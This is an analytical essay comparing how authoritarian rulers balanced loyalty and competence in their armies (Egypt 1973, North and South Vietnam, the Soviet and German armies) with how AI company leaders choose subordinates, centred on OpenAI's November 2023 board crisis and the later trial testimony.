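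Sadat also disagreed with Sadiq about the war. He wanted a small military success that would force the United States to take up the dispute with Israel, and told his commanders that holding "even ten centimeters" of Sinai would help him. Sadiq saw no point in a limited war and wanted to wait until the army could retake the whole peninsula. Sadat thought this would take five to ten years, longer than the economy or the public could bear. He dismissed Sadiq in October 1972, together with the deputy war minister and the commanders of the navy and the Cairo district.

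The new war minister, Ahmad Ismail, had been head of intelligence and had also judged the army unready. He differed from Sadiq mainly in being willing to carry out Sadat's plan anyway. Nasser had dismissed him in 1969, so he owed his return to Sadat. Ismail and Shazly had disliked each other since a quarrel in the Congo in 1960, which may have reassured Sadat, who did not want his generals to unite. Gamasy, the head of operations, did much of the detailed planning.

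Sadat therefore still chose his top commanders for loyalty. But he wanted men who would prepare for a real war as well as obey him, and he fitted his aims to what they told him the army could do.

### The planned crossing and the improvised offensive

Egypt and Syria attacked at 2:05 p.m. on 6 October 1973. While 2,000 guns shelled the Israeli side of the Suez Canal, 8,000 Egyptians crossed in rubber boats. Israel had only about 460 reservists in the forts along the canal and 291 tanks in Sinai. By the next morning Egypt had moved 50,000 men and 400 tanks across. On 8 October the Egyptians beat back a counterattack by an Israeli division.

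On 12 October Sadat ordered an advance to the mountain passes, 50 kilometres or more from the canal. Syria was losing badly and had asked him to draw the Israelis away. Shazly and the commanders of both field armies objected that the attack would take their tanks beyond the protection of their missiles. Ismail obeyed Sadat but got him to accept a day's delay. Gawrych's figures show how different the two operations were:

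| | Crossing, 6–7 October | Offensive, 14 October |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | Months of planning and repeated rehearsal | Ordered two days earlier |
| Attacking force | Five infantry divisions, each with an extra armoured brigade | Four armoured brigades and one mechanised brigade |
| Protection from aircraft | Missiles covered the troops | The objectives lay beyond missile range |
| Egyptian losses | 280 killed, 20 tanks and 15 aircraft by the first morning | About 250 tanks in a day |

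Egypt lost more tanks on 14 October than in the previous eight days combined. The brigades that fought that day came from the reserves west of the canal, which the planners had already thinned to strengthen the crossing. On the night of 15 October, Israeli troops began to cross westward between the two Egyptian field armies. Egypt's Second Army headquarters knew by half past one the next morning, but it underestimated the force and sent too few troops against it, in small groups.

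### Sadat and Shazly

Ismail sent Shazly to the front on 18 October. Shazly returned two days later and asked to bring four armoured brigades back across the canal before the Israelis surrounded the troops on the east bank. Ismail refused, partly because he feared that a withdrawal would start a panic like the one in 1967. Shazly appealed to Sadat, who came to headquarters that night, listened to his generals and announced, "We will not withdraw a single soldier to the west." A few hours later he told his advisers that he would accept a ceasefire. The Israelis then surrounded between 30,000 and 40,000 men of the Third Army. Sadat replaced Shazly with Gamasy that December.

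Sadat already exercised political control over the army before the war. He had overruled Sadiq and decided from the start how far the army would go, so the reading that he let his generals plan the crossing, then took over mid-war and caused a disaster, overstates the change. The difference was that he now asked the army for something its commanders had told him it couldn't do. He had political reasons, since Egypt needed Arab money and could not be seen to abandon Syria, and any land he gave up would have weakened him in negotiations.

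This failure also differed from the one in 1967. Shazly could warn Sadat that the army was in danger, and everyone knew who had the final say. Sadat heard the warning and made a risky choice, whereas Nasser had struggled in 1967 to find out what was happening to his army.

### Brooks and Pollack

*Shaping Strategy* (Brooks 2008) attributes Egypt's record to the balance of power between political leaders and the military. When the two are about equally strong and want different things, each hides information from the other, they compete over appointments, and nobody has clear authority to decide. Nasser and Amer were in this position in 1967. By 1973 Sadat was clearly dominant, so he could consult his officers, hear unwelcome facts and settle disputes.

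Kenneth Pollack puts more weight on how Egyptian officers behaved in battle. In his doctoral thesis, quoted by the Middle East Forum, he concluded that behaviour fostered by Arab culture did most to limit Arab armies. On this view, junior officers in 1973 still waited for orders, shared little information and improvised poorly. Egypt's general staff worked around these habits by writing a detailed plan and drilling each unit in its part, but the same weaknesses reappeared once the fighting went beyond the plan.

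Brooks's theory better explains why Egypt had a realistic plan in 1973 but not in 1967, since the culture had hardly changed in six years. It is weaker at explaining the difference between 6 and 14 October, when the same president commanded the same generals. Pollack's theory fits that difference, but the 14 October offensive is a poor test of it, because tanks that advance over open ground into prepared defences without air cover are likely to lose whoever commands them.

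The slow response to the Israeli crossing is better evidence for Pollack, because Egyptian troops were then fighting near their own bases, but it doesn't show that culture was the cause. A command system that sent decisions up to Cairo would produce the same delays, and rulers in many countries have built such systems. Israeli tank units also attacked without reconnaissance or enough infantry in the first days, so Arab culture isn't needed to explain such mistakes. Egyptian troops could also improvise. Engineers laid floors of wood, stone and steel plates when the gaps in the rampart turned to deep mud. Infantry near the Israeli crossing site destroyed more than half of one Israeli brigade's 97 tanks in a night.

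Brooks's review essay *Making Military Might* (2003) rejected Pollack's broader argument, finding serious flaws in the concepts and methods of Pollack's book *Arabs at War*. Their accounts of Egypt, though, mostly cover different levels of command. Clear political control made honest planning possible, and rehearsal let the army carry out the plan despite weak junior leadership.

### Control before competence

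Saddam improved the Republican Guard by relaxing his own controls. In Egypt, Nasser first had to break the power of Amer, who controlled the army. He and Sadat could then let professional officers train it hard without strengthening a rival. They gained control of the army and made it more competent at the same time because Amer's patronage had damaged both their control and its competence.

Few rulers could copy Egypt's reforms, because only a catastrophic defeat weakened Amer enough to make them possible. Egypt also had years of Soviet aid and a war aim small enough for the army to achieve. Przybyło (2019) judges that Egypt lost the 1973 war militarily but reached its political goal, and Egypt later recovered Sinai by treaty. That outcome owed much to Sadat's diplomacy, so the canal crossing is better evidence of how the army performed.

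Sadat's control also depended on him personally. He kept replacing his senior commanders, including Gamasy in 1978, and no institution took over the task when he died. His successor, Hosni Mubarak, let his defence minister, Abd al-Halim Abu Ghazala, build a following among officers with subsidised flats, special shops and pay rises. According to MERIP, when Mubarak tried to move him out of the defence ministry by offering him the vice-presidency, Abu Ghazala reportedly agreed on condition that he keep the ministry too.

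## Authoritarian armies that fought well under political control

Iraq and Egypt improved their armies only after serious defeats. Some other dictatorships posted a party representative in every unit, watched their officers closely and still fought well. The best-studied example is North Vietnam, which Talmadge compares with South Vietnam between 1954 and 1975. Both states were poor, rural, authoritarian former French colonies whose politicians constantly interfered in the army. Yet the North's army became famous for fighting hard, while most of the South's did badly despite enormous American aid.

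### Two Vietnamese armies

South Vietnam's leaders had good reason to fear their officers. In 1954 the army's chief of staff said openly that he could start a coup with a phone call. Ngo Dinh Diem, who led the country from its first years, survived that threat, a 1957 assassination attempt, a 1960 coup attempt and the 1962 bombing of his palace by two of his own pilots. Officers overthrew and killed him in November 1963. Nguyen Van Thieu, who came to power in 1965, had taken part in coup plots himself.

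North Vietnam had no coup attempts. The Communist Party had built the army, and many leaders held senior posts in both. The secret police watched officers, but they worked mainly against popular uprisings, foreign influence and moderates within the party.

North and South Vietnam chose officers very differently. In 1957 the head of the American advisory mission complained that the South removed efficient officers. A South Vietnamese general later said that Thieu kept good men out of senior posts because he feared they would mount a coup. Close ties to the Americans also counted against an officer, because Washington had tacitly supported the coup of 1963. In the North, party membership helped an officer's career and expulsion from the party ended it, but by the late 1960s military skill mattered more than political credentials.

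The South barely trained its troops. In the first half of 1969, 66 per cent of its manoeuvre battalions did no training, and only 4 per cent trained for a month or more. The government sent unwanted commanders to run the military schools. The North put many of its best officers in charge of training, according to Talmadge's thesis. Its troops rehearsed an attack for anywhere from three days to more than a month, first on sand tables and then on a replica of the target made from stakes and string.

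Diem sent orders straight to corps and division commanders, bypassing the defence ministry and the general staff. The paratroopers, marines and rangers each had a separate chain of command, so he could call on one force if another rebelled. Both he and Thieu moved commanders often.

The North's command system was also awkward at first. In 1952, when the army was taking in many officers who were not communists, the party required political officers to approve every order, down to the platoon level. Commanders and political officers competed for power into the early 1960s, and a few commanders shot their political officers during arguments on the battlefield. As the war grew, the political officers stopped interfering in combat decisions and concentrated on indoctrination, morale and soldiers' personal problems, a role partly like that of a chaplain in a Western army.

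Diem's secret party, the Can Lao, had so many informers among military staffs that some generals hesitated to plan operations with their own subordinates. Thieu later banned even informal communication between officers. North Vietnamese units could talk to each other freely and met after battles to discuss what had gone wrong. Their senior officers argued in print about whether to fight the Americans directly or return to guerrilla war.

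The evidence for this contrast is uneven. Much of Talmadge's evidence about the North comes from its official history and party documents, which probably describe the army partly as the party wanted it to be. Her evidence about the South comes largely from frustrated American advisers and from generals explaining a defeat. Interviews with former communist soldiers provide some independent support, since many of them knew little about politics because their training had put combat first. But soldiers who defected may have been the least indoctrinated.

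### Ap Bac and Hue

On 2 January 1963 about 1,200 South Vietnamese troops attacked some 350 guerrillas near the hamlet of Ap Bac, in the Mekong Delta. The guerrillas belonged to the communist army in the South, which Hanoi directed. The attackers had artillery, helicopters and thirteen armoured personnel carriers. The guerrillas had only rifles, a few machine guns and a mortar with three rounds, but they had dug hidden foxholes along the canals and marked out a field of fire for each automatic weapon. They let the first attackers come within thirty yards before firing.

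The South planned to attack from three sides. The province chief, Major Tho, commanded two of the three groups, and he answered to the interior ministry, not to the division commander running the battle. One of Tho's units asked at least three times for permission to attack, but he refused, apparently because he needed the men to govern his province. The guerrillas brought down four helicopters in about five minutes. The captain of the armoured company, who had a reputation for aggression, repeatedly refused to cross a canal and attack them. The guerrillas escaped after dark.

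Coup-proofing helps to explain the divided command and perhaps the choice of division commander, who had come from an administrative job and was fighting his first battle in the post. It doesn't explain the open rice fields the attackers had to cross, or an American adviser's recommendation to land the reserves 300 metres from the hidden guns.

The South's 1st Division fought much better. It served near the northern border, too far from Saigon to be much use in a coup. Thieu gave it to Ngo Quang Truong, a skilled officer with no interest in politics, who picked battalion commanders for their records and held regular, realistic exercises. When communist troops seized most of the city of Hue on 31 January 1968, Truong's headquarters inside the walled Citadel held out. His division then fought for nearly four weeks beside American marines and other South Vietnamese units to retake the city.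 Talmadge finds that the division performed almost identically to Northern units in the war. It drew its soldiers from the same society and served the same government as the rest of the Southern army, so neither culture nor weak nationalism can fully explain why other units did badly.

But distance from the capital had not made the division loyal. Between 1964 and 1966, several of its commanders sided with Buddhist and student protesters against the government. Paine points out in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma* that an army can betray a ruler by refusing to put down a revolt as well as by staging a coup. Truong had led the paratroopers who suppressed the protests, so Saigon already had evidence of his loyalty when it gave him the division.

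### Why Hanoi could use able officers

The Vietnamese comparison is good evidence that close political control does not by itself ruin an army. It is much weaker evidence about how a ruler who fears his officers could make them competent, because Hanoi's leaders had little such fear. Their party had been organising since the 1930s. Diem took over an officer corps that the French had created, and he could not have built a similar party in a few years.

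The North's army had also spent years fighting the French, which gave it experienced officers and let its leaders see who fought well. Talmadge replies that this did not make its success inevitable. In the late 1950s the party was disorganised and divided over strategy, and Diem nearly destroyed its network in the South. Still, the experience could have helped the North promote and train officers well.

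A strong party doesn't guarantee a good army. China's army fought very well against the United States in 1950 and India in 1962 but poorly against Vietnam in 1979, though the same party was in power throughout. Party rule can make it safe for a government to have able officers, but the government still has to find and train them.

### The Red Army from 1941 to 1945

Unlike Hanoi's leaders, Stalin feared his officers, and he had purged thousands of them shortly before the war. On 16 July 1941, less than four weeks after the German invasion, he restored the political commissars' power to share command with military officers, which he had taken away the year before. *The Russian Soldier during the Second World War*, an article from the military history society BMMHS, reports many cases of commissars shooting commanders for supposedly failing in their duty. On 9 October 1942 Stalin abolished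 dual command again and made the political officers deputies to the commanders.

Stalin also used officers whom his police had imprisoned. Konstantin Rokossovsky spent more than two years in prison before his release in 1940, and later commanded one of the army groups that trapped the Germans at Stalingrad. The police arrested Kirill Meretskov in the first days of the war and released him in September 1941, and he soon had a command again. Stalin evidently needed able officers badly enough to overlook his suspicions, though both men knew what he could do to them if he changed his mind.

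Talmadge argues that Stalin adopted better military practices once Germany became the greatest threat to his rule. She credits these changes and Allied aid with some improvement in how the army fought. The dates fit her argument only loosely. The Red Army began its encirclement at Stalingrad six weeks after Stalin curbed the commissars, but its planners had started work in September, before he did so. By the time of the encirclement, the army also had more tanks and experience, and the Germans were overextended.

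Stalin relaxed the form of control that most directly interfered with giving orders, but he kept secret police informers in the army throughout the war, so he could still learn whether a commander was disloyal.

Many Red Army soldiers did not believe in the cause in 1941, so belief does not explain why the army held together. *What Are We Fighting for?* (2014) describes men from the newly annexed western borderlands leaving their posts and going home. Soldiers from the older Soviet territories deserted too, and some complained that the Bolsheviks had sucked their blood for twenty-five years. German brutality later gave many people a reason to fight that had little to do with Stalin.

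### Repression and Soviet soldiers

Stalin's government also used fear to keep soldiers fighting. Order 270, issued in August 1941, treated men who surrendered as deserters and allowed the arrest of their families. Order 227, issued in July 1942, created penal units for men accused of indiscipline. It also created blocking units to detain or shoot soldiers who retreated.

Rozenas, Talibova and Zhukov (2022), in *Fighting for Tyranny*, asked whether the prewar terror affected how soldiers fought. They used 106 million military records to reconstruct the careers of about 11.6 million soldiers born in Soviet Russia, and counted the prewar political arrests within 10 kilometres of each man's birthplace.

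The police arrested more people in some regions and ethnic groups than in others, so a simple comparison could mislead. Rozenas and colleagues therefore compared soldiers born in the same square of 25 by 25 kilometres, and controlled for ethnicity, year of birth and local conditions such as farmland. They also compared men born on either side of a regional border, where one secret police chief might have been much more zealous than his neighbour. The last two columns of the table give the change in percentage points when the number of arrests near a man's birthplace rises from none to 32:

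| Outcome for the soldier | Share of all soldiers | Same square | Across a border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killed or wounded | 21.4% | +1.8 | +6.3 |
| Missing, captured, deserted or punished | 25.6% | −0.4 | −1.8 |
| Medal for bravery | 17.9% | −0.7 | −3.1 |

The result for men who went missing, surrendered or deserted is statistically weaker than the other two. The border estimates assume that nothing else relevant changed at the border. These numbers come from a 2022 draft, and Rozenas and colleagues report the same pattern in their 2024 article.

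They explain the pattern with two opposing effects. Repression makes a man less willing to fight for the state, but also more afraid of what will happen if he doesn't. Suppose he would make an effort *w* of his own accord, his orders require an effort *k*, and he has seen an amount of repression *r*. If he does less than his orders require, he chooses an effort of

[*w* + *r*(*dk* − *a*)] / (1 + *dr*),

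where *a* measures how much repression alienates him and *d* how much it makes him fear punishment. If he does more than his orders require, he has no punishment to fear, and repression simply reduces his effort to *w* − *ar*. With *k* = 10 and the other three values set at 1, a reluctant soldier who would have made an effort of 2 makes one of 5.5, while a keen soldier falls from 14 to 13. Repression makes the first man more obedient and costs the army some of the second man's initiative.

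The evidence makes it less likely, but doesn't rule out, that the differences arose because the authorities discriminated against men from suspect areas by sending them to more dangerous places and denying them medals. Rozenas and colleagues found no evidence that these men served in units under heavier fire, and the differences remained among soldiers in the same unit at the same time. Commanders' files also did not record how many people the police had arrested near a soldier's home.

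Deaths and injuries are less convincing as a sign of effort. Units with more dead and wounded did gain ground more often, but attacks kill and wound soldiers even when they are no more determined than usual. The study also measures prewar repression, so it cannot show how much the commissars or blocking units contributed.

### The German army under Hitler

German officers had practised delegated command since the nineteenth century. A superior set the aim, and his subordinate decided how to achieve it. Hitler inherited this army in 1933 and increased his control over it without dismantling its methods. Soldiers swore an oath to him personally from 1934. He took over supreme command of the armed forces in 1938 and direct command of the army in December 1941. He also gave senior commanders large secret payments. But according to Talmadge, he appointed and dismissed officers largely for how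 they fought, especially before the attempt to kill him in 1944.

Political demands grew as the war turned against Germany. From the end of 1943 the army had special officers to teach Nazi doctrine. Hitler forbade retreats and interfered in ever smaller movements, leaving senior commanders less freedom, though many junior leaders kept the habits they had learned. Fear also played a part. By common estimates, German military courts had at least 15,000 soldiers executed, compared with 48 in the First World War.

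Capable officers still posed a threat to Hitler. On 20 July 1944 a group of them tried to kill him and seize power, using an official plan for suppressing domestic unrest as a pretext to move troops in Berlin. The coup failed largely because Hitler survived the bomb. He then put Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, in charge of the army's reserves at home. An earlier plot, in 1938, had collapsed when the Munich agreement gave Hitler a victory without war, so his early successes may have protected him as much as his methods of control did.

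The German case shows that an army can stay skilled for years under a dictator who demands personal loyalty. It is a poor guide to building such an army, because Hitler inherited one with a long professional tradition. The army's skill in battle did not keep Germany from losing the war, and it also took part in mass murder.

### Watching able officers instead of avoiding them

In 2020 the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that rulers can gain political control of an army while preserving its fighting power. To do both, they need methods that hinder plotting much more than they hinder fighting.

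A ruler who has political officers watching able commanders may have less need to appoint weak ones. But a political officer who has to approve every order slows the army down and can quarrel with the commander in the middle of a battle. Hanoi and Moscow both kept their political officers but eventually took away most of their influence over combat. This arrangement is less damaging than appointing incompetent commanders, although the ruler must still worry that the political officers will befriend the commanders they watch.

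Shared belief would be better still, since a commander who wants what the ruler wants needs less watching. It probably helped the North's leaders trust each other, but its effect on ordinary soldiers is less clear, since many of them knew little about politics. Fear can keep reluctant men in the line, but if Rozenas and colleagues are right, it also discourages the initiative that delegated command depends on.

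### Survivors, casualties and foreign danger

People study these armies partly because they won or came close, which biases the choice of cases. Talmadge avoids some of this bias by choosing two similar states and including the one that lost. The Red Army is a more misleading model. It lost millions of men in 1941 and survived because the Soviet Union had vast territory and reserves. A smaller country with the same faults might have been conquered before its ruler could correct them.

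Victory can also hide how badly an army fought. The Soviet Union lost more than 11.2 million military personnel, and almost 40 per cent of its battlefield losses were men who surrendered, deserted or went missing. Heavy losses alone prove little because, as Talmadge points out, soldiers may die in large numbers because they are badly led or because training has made them willing to fight to the end. The guerrillas plainly fought better at Ap Bac, even though she puts their dead at about 100 and the South's at about 63. Other accounts give the guerrillas far fewer dead.

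Finally, a ruler may tolerate able officers only while a foreign enemy threatens him. In 1946 Stalin demoted Marshal Georgy Zhukov, his most famous commander, to a provincial post, much as Saddam removed successful commanders after his war with Iran. North Vietnam fits this pattern less well because it formally abolished dual command after its victory, but it still faced foreign threats and was soon at war with Cambodia and China.

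Foreign danger does not always lead a ruler to reform. North Vietnam meant to abolish South Vietnam, but American protection made the North seem a less urgent threat to the South's rulers than the next coup. Even as the Americans withdrew, factional rivalries in Saigon made it harder for the government to respond to the North, which conquered the country in 1975.

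## How far the comparison with AI company leaders holds

Powell and Thyne's definition requires a coup to be illegal, whereas a board has the legal power to dismiss its chief executive. A chief executive who fills the board with friends is therefore weakening the people whose job is to supervise him, not preventing a coup. A dictator can claim that the officers he fears are planning a crime, but a chief executive can't justify guarding against his directors that way.

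A chief executive also has milder means of keeping control. He has no prison or palace guard, and his subordinates can resign. But other people can remove him, as they can the rulers described so far, and this gives him a reason to prefer subordinates who will take his side, even if they are less able.

### Who can remove a chief executive

Four groups could remove the head of an AI company, and a loyal subordinate could help him against each of them:

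| Group | How it could remove him | What a loyalist could do for him |
|---|---|---|
| Board | Vote to dismiss him | Keep bad news from the directors, or vote for him if he has a seat |
| Investors | Replace the directors or withhold money | Vouch for him and warn of chaos if he goes |
| Courts | Order him out of his post | Testify in his favour |
| Staff | Threaten to resign together | Refuse to join, or turn the same threat on the board |

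The power of AI company leaders varies by company. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so its other shareholders cannot force him out. Courts rarely remove company leaders, but Elon Musk asked one to remove Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, from the company's board (Gold and Delouya 2026, *There was a ‘morale boost’ when Elon Musk left OpenAI*).

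Staff at an AI company have more power than soldiers in one respect. A research team can move to a competitor within weeks and take most of its knowledge with it, while a colonel can't take his brigade to another country.

An AI company could lose two kinds of competence if its leader chose people for loyalty. One is the technical skill to build good models. Block's argument that firms full of yes-men do badly in the market applies well to this skill, because customers soon notice when a model is worse than its rivals. The other is the judgment to say that a model is not ready for release. If a safety reviewer is too lenient, nobody may find out for years, so a leader can put a loyalist in that job with few immediate consequences.

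### Five days in November 2023

The best-documented attempt to remove the head of an AI company took place at OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. A non-profit board controlled the business and had a duty to the non-profit's mission, not to investors. Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI but had no seat on the board.

Three directors left OpenAI's board during 2023, reducing it from nine members to six. The six were Altman, Brockman, the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley. Sutskever later testified that he had been considering Altman's removal for at least a year, but that it was not feasible while most of the directors were friendly with Altman. The departures gave Sutskever and the three independents a majority, with four of six seats instead of four of nine.

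On Friday 17 November the four dismissed Altman and took the chairmanship from Brockman, who resigned that day. They said in a statement that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", but gave no examples. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, became interim chief executive.

Over the weekend executives pressed the board to take Altman back. The directors also discussed a merger with Anthropic, a rival founded by former OpenAI staff. According to Sutskever, Anthropic would have taken over the leadership, but the talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. On Sunday night the board replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then announced it would hire Altman and Brockman to run a new research group.

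On Monday staff threatened in a public letter to follow Altman and Brockman to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated both men and resigned. About 500 of the roughly 770 employees had signed in the morning, and more than 700 had by the evening. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in Altman's dismissal.

Late on Tuesday the two sides agreed that Altman would return. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever left the board, while D'Angelo stayed and was joined by Bret Taylor, a technology executive, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary. Altman regained his own seat only in March 2024, along with three more new directors, after a law firm had reviewed his dismissal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, in which it attributed the dismissal to a breakdown of trust and said that Altman's conduct had not required his removal.

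The OpenAI crisis resembles Nawaz Sharif's dismissal of his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, in 1999 more than it resembles a coup against a ruler. In both cases, someone with the authority to dismiss a subordinate did so, and the subordinate's followers refused to accept it. But Musharraf's officers illegally arrested Sharif, while OpenAI's staff only threatened to resign, which they had a right to do.

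The directors had the votes, but unlike the plotters in Luttwak's handbook, they had done little to make sure others would accept the result. Sutskever testified that he had not expected the employees to feel strongly either way, and he thought the process was rushed because the board was inexperienced.

### What witnesses said under oath

Much of the detail comes from a lawsuit that Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now runs a competitor, brought in 2024 over OpenAI's turn from charity to profit. A jury rejected the suit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The verdict doesn't settle whether the directors were right about Altman, because the suit was not about his dismissal.

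Toner told the court that a pattern, rather than any single event, had led to the dismissal. It concerned Altman's "honesty and candor, his resistance of board oversight" (Fortune, 2026). Murati testified that Altman said opposite things to different people and set executives against one another (Khaleej Times, *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'*, 2026). She also said he had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety review (Harrison Dupré, *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI’s Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting*, 2026). When Musk's lawyer questioned Altman about the accusations of dishonesty, Altman mostly asked to see the specific testimony or said he wasn't aware of it.

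Sutskever had written the independent directors a 52-page memo accusing Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". Republic World's *OpenAI Showdown* reports that he gathered evidence for about a year, while Gold and Delouya say months. He did not send the memo to the whole board because he thought Altman would find a way to make the discussions disappear if he learned of them. He sent it by disappearing email to guard against leaks.

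This secrecy weakened the evidence. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati, and Sutskever did not check her account with the other people it named. In the case of the safety review, for example, he had not spoken to the colleague whose opinion Altman was supposed to have misreported, and he admitted that he did not know whether the model had gone through the review. He said he had since learned how important first-hand knowledge is. If he was right about how Altman would react, the directors faced a milder form of a dictator's information problem, because it was hard to check the evidence properly while keeping the inquiry quiet.

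Most of these witnesses had something at stake. Murati runs a competing company, and Toner was defending her own decision. Sutskever still had a financial interest in OpenAI and thought it was probably paying his legal fees, so his criticism of Altman went against his own interest and is more credible. The judge said the outcome would depend on whom the jurors believed, according to Mint's *Musk, Altman Management Styles Come Under Fire at OpenAI Trial*.

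If Altman did set executives against each other, the effect would resemble that of Saddam's rival security agencies, whose chiefs could not easily combine against him. But the reported testimony doesn't establish that Altman intended this effect, or that he chose weak subordinates because they were loyal. Sutskever and Murati, the two executives whose complaints reached the board, were among the most capable people in the company.

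### Why so many staff signed

The letter looks like a mass declaration of loyalty to Altman, and for some staff it probably was. It demanded his return, and hundreds of people said they were willing to change employers to keep working for him.

Employees also had money at stake. They were about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and the shares could have lost most of their value if the company had collapsed. An employee who disliked Altman but owned a lot of shares had good reason to sign. Sutskever said under oath that he had not feared for his own equity, but that tells us little about colleagues who were less wealthy.

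Distrust of the board is a third possible motive. The directors had accused Altman of misleading them but would not say how. Murati, who had also complained about him, pressed them for a fuller justification. Executives warned the board that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, and that this would be inconsistent with its mission. Sutskever recalled that Toner replied, in effect, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. The letter quoted this remark against the board, and staff who cared about their work or their jobs could take it as a sign that the directors were reckless.

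Sutskever and Murati are the best evidence that not every signature showed personal loyalty. Both signed even though they had supplied the case against Altman. Sutskever said he signed to try to keep the company from being destroyed, according to Fortune, and Murati testified that OpenAI had been "at catastrophic risk of falling apart". Two senior people may not be representative of the 700 who signed, but they show that someone could distrust Altman and still sign.

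The speed with which employees signed the letter is also poor evidence that they felt strongly. Signing carried little risk once several hundred colleagues had done so, and not signing could look like siding with the board. The signatories said only that they might leave, and nobody had to carry out the threat.

Separating the motives would require knowing what staff would have done if the board had explained itself, or if a successor they respected had guaranteed the share sale. Nobody seems to have surveyed them in confidence. Later departures don't settle the question. Sutskever left in May 2024, Murati left that September, and other senior researchers left the same year, which suggests that signing did not mean lasting devotion to Altman. But the share sale had gone ahead by then, so people who had signed for the money were also free to leave.

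### Executives who owe their jobs to the boss

Research on ordinary companies offers larger samples. Khanna, Kim and Lu (2015), in *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Fraud*, studied 2,736 American companies from 1996 to 2006. They calculated the share of the four top executives below the chief executive, and the share of directors, who had been appointed during his tenure. They compared these shares with 309 cases of alleged fraud in which the chief executive was personally named. The cases covered 873 of the 17,797 company-years in the sample, or about 5 per cent.

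Fraud is hard to study because researchers see only the cases that come to light. Suppose that 10 per cent of companies with independent executives commit fraud and half of them are caught, while 12 per cent of companies with loyal executives commit it and only 40 per cent of them are caught. The known rate would be 5 per cent with independent executives and 4.8 per cent with loyal ones, so loyalty would look harmless. Khanna and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of committing fraud and the chance of detection together. They also controlled for how long the chief executive had been in office.

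Researchers found that companies were more likely to commit fraud when their leaders had appointed more of the executives and directors. These companies were also less likely to be caught, and their chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs if the fraud came out, which is the protection a leader would hope to get from loyalists.

A dishonest chief executive might appoint accomplices, so the appointments could reflect his character rather than cause the fraud. The study therefore used deaths among executives and directors, which create vacancies the chief executive had not planned. *CEO Connectedness and Corporate Frauds*, a summary of the research by Khanna, Kim and Lu (2014), reports that the result held. Of the usual safeguards, only an independent audit committee, the group of directors that checks the accounts, reduced the danger.

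Shared schools, former employers and clubs had no significant effect on fraud. Khanna and colleagues suggest that people feel more loyalty to someone who gave them a job than to someone they merely know. If so, someone with no previous link to the leader can become a loyalist by being appointed.

Fraud, though, is a failure of honesty and is weak evidence about competence. Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues (2013) come closer to measuring competence in *Bottom-up Corporate Governance*. They call executives independent if they joined the company before the current chief executive took over. Companies with fewer independent executives were less profitable, and their shareholders did worse after large acquisitions. These results held after controlling for the board's independence.

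strategy+business' *The Power of “Independent” Senior Executives* gives figures for about 1,850 large American companies a year between 1992 and 2009. Having fewer independent executives went with an annual return on assets 0.5 to 0.8 percentage points lower, though the article leaves unclear how many fewer. After acquisitions worth more than $300 million, companies with few independent executives lost about 45 per cent of shareholder value over four years, compared with 16 per cent for those with more.

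One explanation is that a chief executive needs his executives' effort to carry out a plan. If they might work half-heartedly on an acquisition they can see is foolish, he has a reason to choose a better one. But companies in trouble also tend to replace their managers, so a lack of independent executives could be either a cause or a result of poor performance.

Murati and Sutskever had both joined OpenAI before Altman became chief executive in 2019, which fits the idea that executives who predate a chief executive act as a check on him. Brockman had too, but he resigned in protest at Altman's dismissal. Murati would count as independent in Landier's study, but as the chief executive's appointee in Khanna's, because she became chief technology officer under Altman.

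The measure for directors has similar problems. When the board dismissed Altman, only Toner among the other five directors had joined during his time as chief executive. By March 2024, five of the six other directors had. This increase is weak evidence that Altman took over the board, because two of the five, Taylor and Summers, joined through a deal with the directors who had dismissed him. Sutskever testified that he knew of no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence.

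When a founder has always run his company, every executive and director joined while he was in charge, so neither measure can be used to tell his critics from his friends.

### Secure founders, mobile researchers and binding contracts

Egorov and Sonin's model implies that a leader who is unlikely to be overthrown can risk appointing more competent advisers. A founder with a majority of the votes should therefore need loyalists less than Altman did in 2023, when four directors could dismiss him. But a founder whom nobody can remove can keep incompetent friends for as long as he likes. OpenAI's founders once asked Musk what would happen to the company if he died while controlling it. By Altman's account, Musk said he might pass it on to his children. Altman was Musk's opponent in court, but the worry about such control is reasonable, because a secure leader may choose good advisers and still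 leave nobody able to correct him.

There seems to be no published comparison of how founder-controlled AI companies and other AI companies choose their executives. Even a careful comparison would prove little, because so few companies build the most advanced models.

The evidence is a better fit for Zakharov's point that capable people with other options are less tied to their leader. Sutskever and Murati each left to start a company, as Anthropic's founders had done a few years earlier. But these are famous cases, and nobody has published data on whether the researchers who leave AI companies are more capable than those who stay, or how often they leave because of the leader. Sutskever said he left because he had a new idea that suited a new company better.

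In November 2023, however, OpenAI researchers' ability to find other jobs helped Altman. They could leave and still work for him, since Microsoft had offered to hire him and, according to the letter, had places for all of them. This made their threat to leave on his behalf believable. A leader of an AI company may therefore be better protected by able staff who would follow him out than by mediocre staff whom nobody else wants to hire.

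Contracts and courts should further weaken the case for mediocre loyalists. Egorov and Sonin note that a dictator cannot carry out his threats once he falls. A contract, however, can impose a penalty for betrayal whoever wins. In the earlier numerical example, with pay of 1, a penalty of 1 would double the bribe needed to tempt the best judge, from 1 to 2. He could then be safe enough for a company leader to hire.

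Contractual penalties help deter an employee from selling secrets to a competitor, but they are much less effective against one who helps the board. The contract is with the company, and directors who have just dismissed the chief executive are unlikely to penalise the person who gave them the evidence. That employee's main risk is that the attempt to dismiss the chief executive fails.

An ousted chief executive also has less to fear than an ousted dictator. Altman had a new job offer within three days of being fired. An executive might still fight hard to stay if he believes his company will build a technology that changes the world, but his life and freedom do not depend on keeping the job.

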